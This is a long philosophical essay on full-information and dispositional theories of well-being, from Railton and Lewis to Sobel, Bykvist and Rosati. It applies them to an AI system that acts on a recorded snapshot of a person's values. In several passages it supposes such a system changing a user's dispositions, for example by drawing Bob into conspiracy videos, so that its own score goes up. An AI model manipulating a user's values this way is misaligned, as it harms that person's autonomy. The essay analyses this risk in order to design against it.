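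Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that this works for things people want for their own sake. David, another unhappy traveller, wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If David-Plus wants him to go because David already loves music, then, according to Zhuang, the value depends on David's state of mind and is no longer objective. If David-Plus loves music only because he was idealized, his enthusiasm gives the actual David no reason to go. And if we can't tell what David-Plus would want without first knowing that the music is good for David, the account is circular.

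The first of these complaints seems weak. Railton claimed only that a person's good doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it, not that it is independent of their psychology, and David's love of music is a fact about him, like his weight. The second complaint is stronger. An informed advisor would know if the actual David was going to stand in the crowd bored, and would then have little reason to send him. But he might send him if David would be enjoying himself by the third song. A frozen disposition helps here because the system can run a fresh copy of s₀ through the evening and see whether he comes to enjoy it.

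### Can someone who knows everything decide anything?

A different worry is that A-plus knows too much to choose. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that a perfectly rational, omniscient agent is impossible:

1. If someone is already certain, on grounds other than their own deliberation, that they will do something, they can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about at least some possible action.
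3. An omniscient agent is certain of all their future actions on such grounds, for instance from complete knowledge of their brain and the laws that govern it.

The first premise needs examining. Someone who has decided to mow the lawn can harmlessly predict that they will, because the prediction rests on the decision. But if a brain scan has already made them certain that they will mow it, they have nothing left to decide.

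A natural reply is that A-plus deliberates about A's choice rather than his own, so he could know everything about A and remain ignorant of his own future. Baker answers that the two are the same person. To give good advice, A-plus must know what A would do in all sorts of hypothetical situations, including the one in which A becomes fully informed and rational. What A would do then is what A-plus would do, so A-plus gains the knowledge of himself that he was supposed to lack. If we take away only that knowledge, A-plus can't advise A on whether to become ideal. Baker illustrates the problem with a case in which only a person who drinks a potion that makes them ideal can stop an army of demons. A-plus can't tell whose side that person would then take.

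Baker aims this argument at theories like Smith's, which explain all reasons for action in terms of an ideal agent, and leaves open whether it also defeats Railton's narrower account of a person's good. The argument poses little problem for the template, because a simulated advisor isn't omniscient and the designer can keep forecasts of the advisor's own output out of its inputs. Lonnie-Plus can recommend clear liquids without having predicted that he will. The argument still applies to questions about becoming much better informed, such as whether Lonnie should take a long medical course. The designer would need another source of advice for those.

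### What the advisor goes by

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, objects that even if A-plus can deliberate, Railton gives him no standard for turning his own desires into wishes for A. John's wish that his neighbour would clean their shared path more often shows what suits John, not what is good for the neighbour. If A-plus wants leisure for himself and hard work for A, we should suspect him of a perverse wish to see A suffer. Calling A and A-plus the same person doesn't remove the problem, because they no longer have the same goals.

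Railton has a partial answer. His A-plus imagines being in A's place, like a man leaving instructions for a time when he will have lost his memory. A-plus can therefore rely on concern for himself, whereas John would need goodwill towards a neighbour. But this doesn't settle which tastes A-plus should plan by. A wine lover who expects to lose his palate might stop buying good wine, or he might want to keep drinking it because he despises the cheap kind.

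Shemmer rejects the fix of stipulating that A-plus is benevolent, because to be benevolent towards someone is to want their well-being, which the theory was supposed to explain. Telling A-plus to leave out whatever A won't enjoy has the same fault, because Shemmer thinks a desire-based theory must explain pleasure too.

Shemmer then tries four readings of what A-plus is asked to want. The example is a man about to drink bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, thinking it is gin.

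- A-plus simply wants the man to stop wanting the drink. But the man has learned nothing new, so his desire would vanish for no reason he could understand. A reasonable advisor wouldn't wish that on him except to prevent something worse.
- A-plus wants the man to lose the desire on the assumption that he has all of A-plus's information. That turns him into A-plus, and the difference between advice and example disappears.
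- A-plus assumes only that the man will learn of the advice. The change of desire now has an explanation, but A-plus still has no standard for deciding what to advise.
- A-plus gives only advice that he could justify to the man, or to somebody the man has good reason to trust.

Shemmer thinks that only the last reading is coherent, but that it leaves out too much. For example, a man in the mood for an action film goes to the latest Bond film. It is a good action film, but he has a terrible time and wishes he had seen a drama. Most of us would agree that the drama would have been better for him, and A-plus knew this all along. Yet according to Shemmer, nothing the man could have learned beforehand would have justified advising him to see the drama, since he wanted a good action film and this was one. The advice is justified by how the evening would have felt, which neither he nor anyone he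 trusts could check.

This seems too strict. People do take such advice from a friend who has often been right about their evenings, and they could come to trust a system with a long record of correct forecasts in a similar way. If Shemmer is right, though, the template can use only advice about means to ends that the person already has or should have. A designer could then discard most of U, keep a list of those ends and look up the facts, which was already enough to fix the case of the glass of bleach.

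Circularity is less of a problem for a designer, who is not trying to define well-being. The designer can instruct the simulated advisor to care about the person, but must then spell out what caring involves, and that part of the advice will come from the designer. Alternatively, the designer can rely on whatever attitude the recorded person takes towards less informed versions of themselves. Some people look back on their younger selves with affection, but others feel contempt, and an advisor based on someone contemptuous might recommend hard work for the reason Shemmer suspected.

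## 1989: Lewis on desiring to desire, and on whose dispositions count

The American philosopher David Lewis asked what a person would want to want after fully imagining it. His view needs only one model, whereas Railton's template needs two because the advisor differs from the person being advised. Lewis set out this view in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a 1989 symposium with Michael Smith and Mark Johnston. The three had discussed the subject so much that they sometimes couldn't tell whose ideas were whose, but they still disagreed.

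Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (reprinted 1999) starts from the schema that something of the right kind is a value if and only if, under ideal conditions, we would be disposed to value it. Because a disposition concerns what would happen, something can be a value on Lewis's theory even if nobody has yet imagined it properly, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

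Lewis completes the schema by answering five questions: what it is to value something, what kinds of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the schema would still hold if people had been different. A designer who freezes dispositions needs to answer the same questions.

### Wanting to want

Lewis answers the first question by saying that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who hates his addiction desires the drug but doesn't value it, because he wishes he didn't want it. Holton and Berridge (2014) describe how an addict's desire can become insulated from considerations that would normally undermine it, so that he keeps taking the drug even though he knows he may lose his family and friends as a result.

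Sennett's drinker is a problem for Brandt's test because his craving survives it. Lewis's account handles the case better, since it implies that the drinker doesn't value drink if he wishes to be rid of the craving, even if the facts about his liver barely affect his thirst.

Where Harsanyi would have recorded the addict's considered judgement, Lewis records what the addict desires to desire, which is itself a desire and so links value to motivation. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, points out that this link is indirect, because someone can want to want a thing without wanting it, and may not even want to want it until he has imagined it under ideal conditions.

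Second-order desires aren't always wiser than first-order ones, either. Suppose Ruth grew up in a family that thought ambition vulgar, and she wishes she could stop wanting a promotion. On Lewis's theory, whether the promotion is a value depends on what she would want to want after fully imagining both the new job and life without it, rather than on her present wish. Imagining them might cure her of her embarrassment, but if it doesn't, the readout will still reflect her upbringing.

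The second question is what kinds of thing can be values, and a system could easily get it wrong. Lewis thought that every desire is ultimately a desire about oneself. In letters of 1991 that Nolan discusses, Lewis distinguishes pursuing a value, by trying to have some quality oneself, from promoting it, by trying to make it common in the world. If Ruth values being a good friend, an AI system can't pursue that value on her behalf by writing warm messages in her name or by promoting friendship among strangers. It could remind her of a friend's birthday and leave the rest to her.

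A list of Ruth's values would also leave out some of her duties. Lewis thought it could be wrong to steal from people even when giving the money to distant strangers would do more good. Nolan argues that Lewis's account of value doesn't explain why anyone would be motivated to respect such a limit. A designer who built a system to promote whatever Ruth wants to want would need to record separately what she thinks the system must not do on her behalf.

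### Imagining instead of knowing

For Lewis, conditions are ideal when the person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question, which requires imagining vividly and in detail what it would be like if it were realised.

A list of true statements can't do this job. Someone could learn the temperature, rainfall and hours of daylight for every day of an Arctic winter and still have no idea what living through one is like. In his work on the mind, Lewis argued that knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities, such as remembering the experience, imagining it and recognising it when it comes again, rather than knowledge of a further fact. If he was right, adding to the list wouldn't help, because the person lacks those abilities.

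Used as a template, Lewis's theory takes imagined experiences as the inputs i₁, …, iₙ and reads out second-order desires at the end. The snapshot must include the person's powers of imagination, and "fullest possible" leaves unclear whose limits apply. If the limits are the person's own, someone with a poor imagination may reach only a thin acquaintance. But giving them a better imagination would change the person who was recorded, as lifting the limits on attention did in Brandt's test. David Enoch later asked more generally why these conditions, and not others, should count as ideal.

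Lewis's condition suggests that the process should stop when there is nothing left to imagine, which is less arbitrary than choosing a number of steps. But it doesn't remove the problem of presentation. Full acquaintance with nursing includes both the night shifts and the grateful patients, and a person who can't picture everything at once must imagine some parts before others.

Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, describes a similar method as the standard way to find out what has basic value. You get clear about what a thing is like and see whether you respond to it. She then asks why people do this. If they only want the answer, they should welcome an oracle who could tell them. But they may want to do the thinking and feeling themselves, in which case they would not want the oracle to tell them. She recommends that defenders of dispositional theories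 take the second view.

An AI that consults a frozen disposition is an oracle of this kind. Few people would mind if it chose their hotel, but many would prefer to do the imagining themselves when deciding whether to have children. A system could help by showing them what life is like with and without children. However, it would then be influencing the living person, which the snapshot was supposed to make unnecessary.

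### Who "we" are

Lewis lets the meaning of "we" depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. If everyone would value the same things under ideal conditions, a speaker can speak for everyone. If not, the speaker speaks for a smaller group and, as Nolan explains, in the extreme case may speak only for himself.

This makes the theory relativist. If a man would value solitude after fully imagining it and his sister wouldn't, they may both be right when he calls it a value and she denies it, because each speaks for a different "we". People can still be wrong about what is a value. Lewis insists that something isn't a value just because people think it is, and the man could be mistaken about how he would respond to a month alone.

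The size of the group matters a lot if the system serves many people. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives the general form of response-dependent theories like this one: a thing has a property if *every* being of a specified sort would respond to it in a specified way under specified conditions. On that formula, one dissenter among a million people is enough to stop something from being a value for the group. Including more people can shorten the list of values, and for humanity as a whole the list might be empty.

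The designer of a personal assistant would most obviously limit "we" to the user. Because the user's dispositions change, the designer also has to decide whether "we" means the user now or the user at every age.

### If we had been different

Lewis's fifth question leads to the objection that worried him most. Human psychology could have been different. Lewis imagines people who would prize "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else", however well they knew what they were choosing (quoted in Koons 2003, *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*). The theory seems to imply that these would then have been values, which Lewis says "seems wrong".

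A common reply is to rigidify the definition, which means tying it to people as they actually are. Suppose Ana is the tallest person in a room, but Ben would have been the tallest there if she had stayed at home. The phrase "the person who is *actually* the tallest" still refers to Ana when we imagine her at home. To apply this to values, let V(w) be the set of things that people in a possible world w would value under ideal conditions, and let @ be the actual world.

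- Plain definition: x is a value in w if and only if x is in V(w).
- Rigidified definition: x is a value in w if and only if x is in V(@).

In a world where people would value seasickness, it is a value under the plain definition but not under the rigidified one, because people in the actual world would not value it.

A common moral conviction seems to support the second definition. Thompson (2020), in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, notes that slavery would remain immoral even if everyone came to accept it. The plain definition can allow for this if only people's beliefs change, since they might still be disposed to reject slavery once they had fully imagined a slave's life. If their dispositions change too, rigidifying is needed to keep slavery immoral.

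Lewis doubted that rigidifying solves the problem. Suppose the people who would value seasickness use the word "value" by the same rule as we do, tying it to people as they actually are. By "actually" they mean their own world, so they can say truly, in their language, that seasickness is a value. Rigidifying prevents us from saying that seasickness would have been a value in their situation, but it gives us no reason to think that our dispositions are better than theirs. Lewis thought it made the worry harder to express without removing it.

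Lewis therefore conceded that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying that different dispositions would have made different things values. If a value must be something that would be a value whatever people were like, then strictly speaking there are no values. He thought the things we would be disposed to value are still near enough to deserve the name.

### The snapshot as a rigidified definition

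Freezing a person's dispositions holds them fixed across times, just as rigidifying holds them fixed across possible worlds. Let V(t) be what Bob, as he is at time t, would want to want after full imaginative acquaintance. A system without a snapshot evaluates events at t by V(t), whereas a system with a snapshot from time 0 evaluates them by V(0), however Bob has changed since.

Lewis's worry applies here too. Suppose one designer records Bob in March, before he sees any conspiracy videos, and another records him in June, after they have changed him. Unless Bob in June would give up his new tastes if he fully imagined where they lead, the first system will keep him away from the videos and the second will keep supplying them. Both systems follow the same rule, but each uses its own record as the standard, and the rule gives no reason to favor the March record over the June one.

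A snapshot does have one advantage that rigidifying lacks. No one can move us to another possible world, but an AI system can change Bob's dispositions between March and June, and using a snapshot from March removes its direct incentive to do so. This is a good reason to choose the earlier date, even if the March Bob isn't wise. But it is only a reason to distrust changes that the system causes, not those that come from a friendship, a bereavement or ten more years of life.

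The worry is also more pressing for engineers than for philosophers of language. The people who love seasickness are imaginary and can't object to our definition, but the system acts in the life of a real person, the later Bob, by standards he may no longer share.

Suppose someone had recorded a slaveholder's values in 1800 for a system to act on. His frozen verdict would have been that slavery is acceptable, but his frozen dispositions might have led him to reject it once he had fully imagined being a slave. This possibility is the best case for freezing dispositions instead of verdicts. Many real slaveholders saw slavery every day and kept their opinion, but Lewis's condition demands far more than seeing, since the man would have to imagine a slave's life from the inside. Whether that would have been enough depends on his dispositions in 1800. If it wasn't, the system would go on defending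 slavery on his behalf.

### Smith and Johnston look for something firmer

Smith's paper concerns rightness, which he thinks needs more than a contingent disposition. The philosopher Philippa Foot had noted that the people of Leningrad defended their city through the siege without supposing that reason required them to love it. She thought morality could work the same way, as the common cause of people who happen to love justice. Smith replies that someone from Leningrad doesn't think a Berliner is mistaken to love Berlin, but we do think a person who cares nothing for justice is mistaken. If their indifference turned out to be only a difference in upbringing, he thinks we would be right to panic.

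We might resist the panic by saying that we dislike the versions of ourselves who wouldn't care about justice. Smith finds no comfort in this, because those versions would dislike us in return. His point applies almost unchanged to a snapshot of how a person would revise their values. An idealistic student may dread becoming a comfortable lawyer, and the lawyer may later find the student insufferable. Both attitudes are sincere, but neither shows which of the two should be in charge.

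On Smith's own account, an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. His example is a principle of limited altruism: if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, doing it is to that extent desirable. If such principles are valid, every rational creature who reasons by them will form the same desire. Lewis objects that calling the disposition to value genuine values part of "rationality" merely "juggles" terms. Smith disagrees, but he admits that there may be no valid principles of this kind. In that case ordinary moral judgements would be false, or we would have to revise what we mean by them.

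If Smith is right, the date of the snapshot doesn't matter for moral questions, since good reasoning from any record should lead to the same answer. A designer could look for signs of this by running records of different people, or of one person at different ages. Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, because it might reflect what humans happen to have in common, or the principles the designer wrote into the update rule U. If those principles include limited altruism, which is itself a claim about what is desirable, the designer has supplied part of the conclusion.

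Smith's argument also does not settle most of a person's private choices. He accepts that two people may simply differ in taste about the painters Turner and Pollock. Choosing a career or home may be more like a matter of taste than a question of justice, and the answer would then still depend on which dispositions the designer recorded.

Johnston (1989) agrees with Smith that being disposed to value something isn't enough. He ties value to what we have substantive reason to value, so people whose dispositions favoured seasickness could all be wrong. Koons, who rejects theories like Lewis's, thinks this type of account is much less exposed to relativism because it concerns the responses things merit, not only those they cause. The hardest part for a designer remains, however, because a simulation can show what a recorded person would want to want, but someone would still have to judge whether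 he had good reason to.

### When imagining one life shuts out another

Lewis's schema applies to possible values one at a time, but a person may not be able to imagine all of them together. Suppose Ruth is choosing between a silent religious order and a job as a financial trader. To imagine trading fully, she has to feel the pull of quick decisions and large sums, and silence may then seem empty. Once she has fully imagined the silence, she may be unable to recover the excitement. In that case, what she wants to want depends on which life she imagines second.

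The designer can avoid this by making two copies of s₀ and acquainting each with one life. If both copies want to want the life they have imagined, then by Lewis's schema both lives contain something of value. Lewis would not have objected. Nolan reports that Lewis was convinced values are so diverse and conflicting that even God could not pursue some without betraying others, and in 1989 Lewis declined to say how to balance them.

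Ruth still has to choose. The designer could give each copy the other's report, but a report only adds another true statement and doesn't acquaint the copy with the other life. The designer also can't compare the strength of the two copies' desires, because neither copy has rated both lives on its own scale.

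## 1994: Sobel on whether one informed viewpoint can compare different lives

One copy of Ruth now knows the convent from the inside, and the other knows the trading floor. An ideal advisor would have to know both, so that a single person could tell Ruth which life is better for her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that nobody could be in that position and that full-information theories are therefore unworkable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

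1. On a full-information theory, how good a life is for Ruth depends on how a fully informed Ruth would rank it among the lives open to her.
2. To rank the lives, she has to know what each would be like for the Ruth who lives it.
3. For some lives, no description gives her this knowledge, so she has to live them.
4. If she remembers the earlier lives while living the later ones, the memories colour the later lives. She doesn't find out what those would have been like without the memories.
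5. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she has to get all the memories back before she can compare. By then she is unlike the Ruth who lived any of the lives, and her memories may not convey what they were like.
6. So no single informed Ruth can rank all the lives, and the theory can't tell us which is best for her.

Lewis had already denied that a list of true statements could acquaint anyone with an Arctic winter. Sobel adds that living through the alternatives doesn't solve the problem of comparing them either.

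### Three ways to inform Ruth

Suppose the snapshot s₀ records Ruth at 22, before she has tried either life. On the *report model*, the system describes both to her. She reads that the sisters come to notice small sounds, that most of them stop missing conversation, and that a trader who loses two million pounds before lunch feels sick until the evening. These descriptions are true, but Ruth has never been silent for a whole day, so she has to imagine the convent from whatever quiet she has known. To imagine the loss, she may have nothing closer to draw on than a failed exam.

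The alternative is the *serial model*, on which she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. Ruth trades for thirty years, becomes 22 again with her memories intact, and joins the convent. She now experiences the silence as a rest from ringing phones, which a sister who joined straight from university can't. In the notation of the first section, the designer needs to know about the state U(s₀, convent), but this procedure produces U(U(s₀, trading), convent). If Ruth joins the convent first, her memories of it change her experience of trading in the same way. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) gives a simple example. If all of someone's possible lives include 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination has its full effect only in the first one they live.

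This is path dependence. Repetition could sometimes remove it for Ines, but not for Ruth, because she can't go back to not knowing a life once she has lived it.

On the *amnesia model*, Ruth trades for thirty years and forgets it, spends thirty years in the convent and forgets that, and then regains all the memories. Campbell compares the process to a dream that seems real while it lasts and that the dreamer vividly recalls on waking. Ruth can therefore experience each life just as she would have if she had lived only that one. The problem is that she has to compare the lives as someone who remembers both, though she lived each without any memory of the other.

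A designer who wants to simulate this last step also lacks the data to do it. The snapshot may contain good evidence of how Ruth responds to news, arguments and new surroundings, but it contains none of how she would respond to recovering sixty years of memories at once. Neither she nor anyone else has ever done so, so the designer would have to invent that part of U.

### When the memories come back

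Sobel raises four objections to ideal advisors, and two of them concern this awakening. One is that remembering a life may be quite unlike living it if the person's standpoint (the concerns, feelings and capacities from which they evaluate options) has changed. In the convent, Ruth was content to spend an evening with soup, bread and an hour of reading. When she recalls that evening alongside thirty years of restaurants and bonuses, she may remember that she was content but no longer understand why.

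People sometimes manage this kind of recall and sometimes fail. Some people who have left a religion can describe their old faith so fairly that believers recognise it, while others can only mock it. A designer can also test Ruth's recall, which someone who merely imagines the case can't do. The system can store what each copy of Ruth reported at the time and ask the awakened Ruth to guess those reports. If she guesses that the nun was miserable, but the nun said otherwise, the test has revealed a distortion, though it doesn't show what an undistorted Ruth would prefer.

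The other objection is that the process might drive her mad. A theorist can stipulate that the advisor is sane, but crazy88 warns that anyone similar enough to Ruth to speak for her might go mad, in which case the stipulation would rule out every suitable advisor. The worry strikes gwern as anthropomorphism, the mistake of expecting human reactions from something that isn't human. That criticism would be fair if the advisor were an AI built from scratch, but this advisor speaks for Ruth only because the designer derived it from her, and her reactions are what the designer set out to record. A better reply is that two lifetimes of memories might be bearable, but a full-information theory calls for memories of all the lives Ruth could lead.

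Even a sane advisor with a perfect memory might decide that Ruth would be better off dead. Having lived without ignorance or confusion, the advisor may see Ruth's life as we might see our own after severe brain damage. Sobel objects that this judgement could reflect how far Ruth's life falls short of the advisor's rather than how good her life is.

Suppose a life barely worth living is worth 0, and the convent is worth 30 to Ruth, trading 20, and the advisor's own existence 1,000. An advisor who measures from its own level sees losses of 970 and 980, and may conclude that neither life is worth having. But it still ranks the convent above trading, so a designer could use that ranking and ignore the advisor's opinion on whether to live. The system then could not help a dying patient decide whether to continue treatment, and crazy88 accepts that death may sometimes really be of value to someone.

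### A voice for every date

The "too many voices" objection is the most important of the four for anyone who wants to freeze a person's dispositions. People's standpoints change over the years, so a person has a different informed self for each date. Campbell's example is Susan, who is now 50. A theorist could idealize her at 5, at 20 or today. If only someone who has lived a whole life is qualified to judge, the theorist must idealize Susan at the end of her life. But many lives are still open to her, and she would be a different person at the end of each.

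crazy88 explains that the obvious solutions all have problems. Picking one voice seems arbitrary. Combining the voices requires a way to weigh what Susan wants at 20 against what she wants at 50, which is as hard to find as a way to weigh the wants of two different people. One AI proposal has the voices vote and trade in a simulated parliament. Anyone who expects all the voices to agree needs to argue for that.

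A designer who chooses a snapshot date chooses one of the person's viewpoints. An early date may protect the record from tampering, as it did with Bob in March, but it doesn't give Susan's views at 20 any authority over what is good for her at 50.

Sobel later suggested how a person's viewpoints at different dates might share authority. Bramble, reviewing Sobel's 2016 book *From Valuing to Value*, reports that Sobel makes a person's reasons for action depend on the informed concerns they have at every time in their life. Taken literally, this would give a grown man a reason to drive a fire engine because he longed to as a boy. Sobel therefore considers counting only "now-for-now" desires, which concern how things go at the time of the desire.

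If a designer adopted this rule, a snapshot of Susan's values at 20 would apply only to her life at 20, which is already past. The system would have to learn everything else by forecasting Susan at later ages or by asking her. A frozen disposition could still help with the forecasts, but the values it starts from would no longer have special authority.

### When the choice changes the chooser

What a person prefers may depend on which option they take. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a philosopher who can either teach in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. Whichever life the philosopher chooses, they will come to prefer it, so an adviser can at least avoid causing regret.

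Bykvist's other case is worse. A woman is wondering whether to marry. If she does, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that hers falls short of them and wish she were single. If she stays single, she will be less demanding and wish she were married. Bykvist represents a case of this type with numbers, where a positive number means that she favours a life, a negative one that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral:

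| | Her attitude to married life | Her attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist assumes for simplicity that the woman has the same attitudes throughout each life. If we let them change at the wedding, the date of the snapshot matters. A system that recorded her while she was single helps her to marry, and one that recorded her as a wife helps her to leave. If the system updates its record after every change, she may spend her life marrying and divorcing. Taking the snapshot before she decides and running one copy of her through each life doesn't help either, because each copy recommends the life that the other one has.

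Bykvist agrees that full information settles the matter for people who want to be married only on condition that they will still want it later. If such a person knew that she wouldn't like being married, she might no longer want to be. But ideals usually come without that condition. Someone who now wants to be honest wants it even for a future in which they have become dishonest and stopped caring. Similarly, someone who thinks of marriage as sacred has no reason to think it less sacred because she expects to be unhappy in it.

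A theorist could also guarantee agreement by defining ideal selves as desiring only what is objectively desirable. Bykvist replies that this would make the ideal selves redundant. Likewise, a designer who already knew what was objectively desirable wouldn't need to simulate anybody.

Even agreement between the voices may not show which life is better. In another of Bykvist's examples, applied here to Ruth, she would feel neutral about her own life as a nun (0) and mildly dislike the idea of trading (−2). As a trader, she would favour her own life (6) but favour the convent more (8). She would prefer the convent in either life, so it seems to be better for her. But she would be glad of her life as a trader and indifferent to her life as a nun, so only trading seems to be good for her. These conclusions conflict, because a life that isn't good for her can't be better than one that is.

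Bykvist concludes that a person's preferences between two lives don't determine which is better for them. If that is right, a designer could consult an informed Ruth from each life, get the same recommendation from both, and still send her to the wrong place.

### Judging a life without living it

In a 2006 philosophy dissertation, Anton Tupa denies that the advisor has to live the lives. Tupa thinks an advisor could assess them without error from true statements about them, and doesn't see why knowing what an experience is like should matter much to evaluating it.

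Much ordinary planning supports him. People choose schools they have never attended and retirement homes they have never lived in, and some choose well. The true statements could also include what the copies of Ruth reported, for example that the trader slept badly, or that the nun missed her brother but at 50 wouldn't have changed places with anyone.

Ruth has to draw on her own experience to understand much of what reports like these mean. If the trader rates her stress at 8 out of 10, Ruth needs some idea of what an 8 feels like. The system could tell her that it resembles the week of her final exams, and for many experiences such a comparison will be close enough. But Sobel's argument requires only that such comparisons fail for some lives, and a life with thirty years of near silence is plausibly one of them.

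### Two lives at a time

Campbell accepts that the advisor must live the lives under amnesia but makes the comparison less demanding. The advisor compares two lives at a time, as often as she likes, and says which was more satisfying or that she can't tell, which counts as a tie. A life scores two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. Suppose Ruth clearly finds the convent more satisfying than trading but can't rank nursing against either. The convent scores 3, nursing 2 and trading 1, which gives a rough ranking even though two of the three comparisons were ties.

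Campbell concedes that nobody can fully appreciate at the same moment both a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it. But people know whether they like chocolate or strawberry ice cream better, even though they can't fully appreciate both tastes at once either.

The comparison with ice cream works partly because Campbell ranks only how satisfying each life feels, which he takes to be a fact about the experience. He expects anyone who had the same experiences to rank them the same way. He doesn't say that the most satisfying life is the best one, and he notes that some people might find the life of a serial killer the most satisfying. Campbell admits that if there are no facts about how satisfying a life is, the problem of too many voices returns, and that he knows of no adequate solution to it.

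Ideal-advisor theories need a ranking of what Ruth would want. The comparison with ice cream is weaker here because thirty years of prayer may well change what Ruth cares about, while tasting strawberry before chocolate doesn't do that to the taster.

The points can mislead here too. Suppose the awakened Ruth prefers the convent to trading, trading to nursing, and nursing to the convent. Each life wins once and loses once, so all three score 2 and look equal, although she didn't find any two of them equal. A circle like this can appear even if she isn't confused. Bykvist constructs one from three lives in which each self ranks all three consistently. The circle appears when we compare each pair of lives by what the two selves who live them agree on.

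### Scoring each life from the inside

Bykvist's own solution doesn't need a judge who knows more than one life. It compares how strongly the person would favour each life while living it. In the marriage table, these numbers are on the diagonal, −2 for marrying and 6 for staying single. The woman should therefore stay single, however much she then envies her married friends. By the same method, Ruth should trade, since 6 is more than 0.

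Sobel has moved in a similar direction. Bramble reports that in a postscript to the 1994 paper, Sobel doubts that a subjectivist theory needs to unite so much experience in one mind. Comparing futures in pairs might be enough. Or we might measure how far a person's preferences are satisfied within a single life, say 74 percent, without considering any other life. Sobel calls theories of the second kind "isolatable".

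An isolatable theory suits a designer because the system can run two separate copies of Ruth without having to merge their memories. Bramble doubts that Ruth's preferences about her own life could have much authority if she knows little about the lives she might have had. A nun who has never heard of trading may be content partly for that reason. The designer also still has no common scale for comparing the two copies' ratings.

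More seriously, scoring from the inside brings back the danger that freezing was supposed to remove. The converted Bob loves his conspiracy videos, so the life in which the system converts him may get the highest score. Bykvist avoids this by assuming that all the attitudes in his tables are rational, autonomous and authentic. A designer can't assume this and would need a test for whether an attitude is autonomous.

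If the designer goes back to a snapshot, Bykvist's objection to rigidifying applies. The standard would no longer adapt when the person changes, and that adaptability is one of the main attractions of basing well-being on preferences. As a compromise, the designer could use the snapshot to decide which changes in herself Ruth would accept, discard the lives that involve any others, and score the rest from the inside. Bob before the videos would presumably refuse to become a conspiracy theorist. But Ruth at 22 might also refuse to become religious, without knowing what she was refusing.

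### Asking for less

All of this assumes that the advisor must rank every life. But many useful concepts leave some cases open. The word "bald" is useful even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Similarly, if some informed versions of Ruth would choose the convent and others would choose trading, we could say that neither life is better for her.

This is a reasonable reply to the problem of too many voices. It does less to answer the objections about amnesia, because if no version of Ruth can be properly informed about both lives, there are no informed verdicts that could conflict. People also need an advisor mainly for choices between very different lives that both have something to offer, not to tell them that a year of teaching is better than a year in prison. Those harder comparisons are the most likely to stay open, so the reply leaves designers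 without help where they most want it. The system could at least recognise such a choice and leave it to Ruth.

The philosopher Mark Murphy suggested another fallback for ideal-advisor theories in 1999, while arguing that a theory of well-being should use people's actual desires, not hypothetical ones. Sobel's criticisms apply to theories that require full information, so a theory that required less might escape them. Suppose Ruth's good depends on what she would want after a month in a convent and a month on a trading floor. A person could actually live through both months and remember them without going mad.

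The limit is hard to justify. If a second month in the convent would have changed Ruth's mind, it is unclear why her good should depend on the first month alone. Theorists appealed to full information because any smaller amount might leave out the fact that matters. An engineer still has to stop somewhere, and can defend a limit by the time and effort that going further would take, much as Rawls defended an end to deliberation. A limit defended this way is part of the method for estimating Ruth's good, not part of its definition.

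### A judge who makes mistakes

Gwern objects that Sobel's argument relies on a hidden premise, that the judge must never err. Without this premise, an advisor with amnesia may sometimes misremember a life and still be worth consulting. The premise would also rule out every other moral theory. For example, a bomb might be set to explode only if a certain computer program eventually stops running. No general method can determine whether a program will stop, so a utilitarian deciding what to do about the bomb may get it wrong, but this hardly refutes utilitarianism.

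Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether the advisor's preferences determine what is good for a person or only indicate it. The utilitarian's mistake about the bomb concerns something independent of the utilitarian's opinion. But Sobel targets the view that informed preferences ground a person's good, so that nothing else settles which life is better for Ruth. On that view, an advisor who misremembers the convent isn't fully informed, so her preference doesn't count. If nobody can be fully informed, there is no right answer for her to approximate.

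If informed preferences only track what is good, however, gwern's reply is a good one, because an indicator can be useful without being perfect. Fumagalli, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, discusses an evidential account of this sort, on which the preferences of people who judge well are reliable indicators of what is good for them. Similarly, crazy88 argues that an AI designer needs a single person's extrapolated volition to help a system find out with reasonable accuracy what is of value to that person, and that it needn't define that value.

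The distortions that Sobel describes are likely to be systematic, so the system couldn't correct them by running the simulation many times and averaging the results, though that would help if the advisor's mistakes were random. If thirty years of restaurants make the awakened Ruth undervalue an evening of soup and reading, they will do so every time the system wakes her.

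## 1995: Rosati on the advisor as a different person

Suppose an engineer solved every memory problem Sobel raised, and the awakened Ruth, now able to compare the convent and the trading floor accurately, recommended the convent. Ruth at 22 might still ask why she should care what this much older and stranger woman wants for her. The American philosopher Connie Rosati pressed that question in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), published a few months after Sobel's paper in the same journal.

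Rosati first grants that a fully informed advisor could exist, and argues that its wishes may have no authority for the person it advises. She then argues that the idea of such an advisor doesn't make sense.

### What a person could care about

Rosati starts from internalism about a person's good, which requires that what is good for someone be something they could care about. Railton accepted a version of this requirement when he rejected an "intolerably alienated" conception of a person's good. "Could" needs a limit, because enough brain surgery could make almost anyone care about almost anything. Rosati limits it to what she calls ordinary optimal conditions, in which the person is free of emotional distress and has the available information. A grieving man may take no interest in his garden, but the garden can still be good for him if he would care about it once his grief eased.

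The conditions have to be ordinary for a reason. If the test were whether someone would care once fully informed, a full-information theory would pass automatically, since it defines a person's good by what the informed person wants. Rosati therefore takes the advisor's wishes back to the actual person. In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), she develops this into "two-tier internalism", on which something can be good for a woman only if it meets two conditions:

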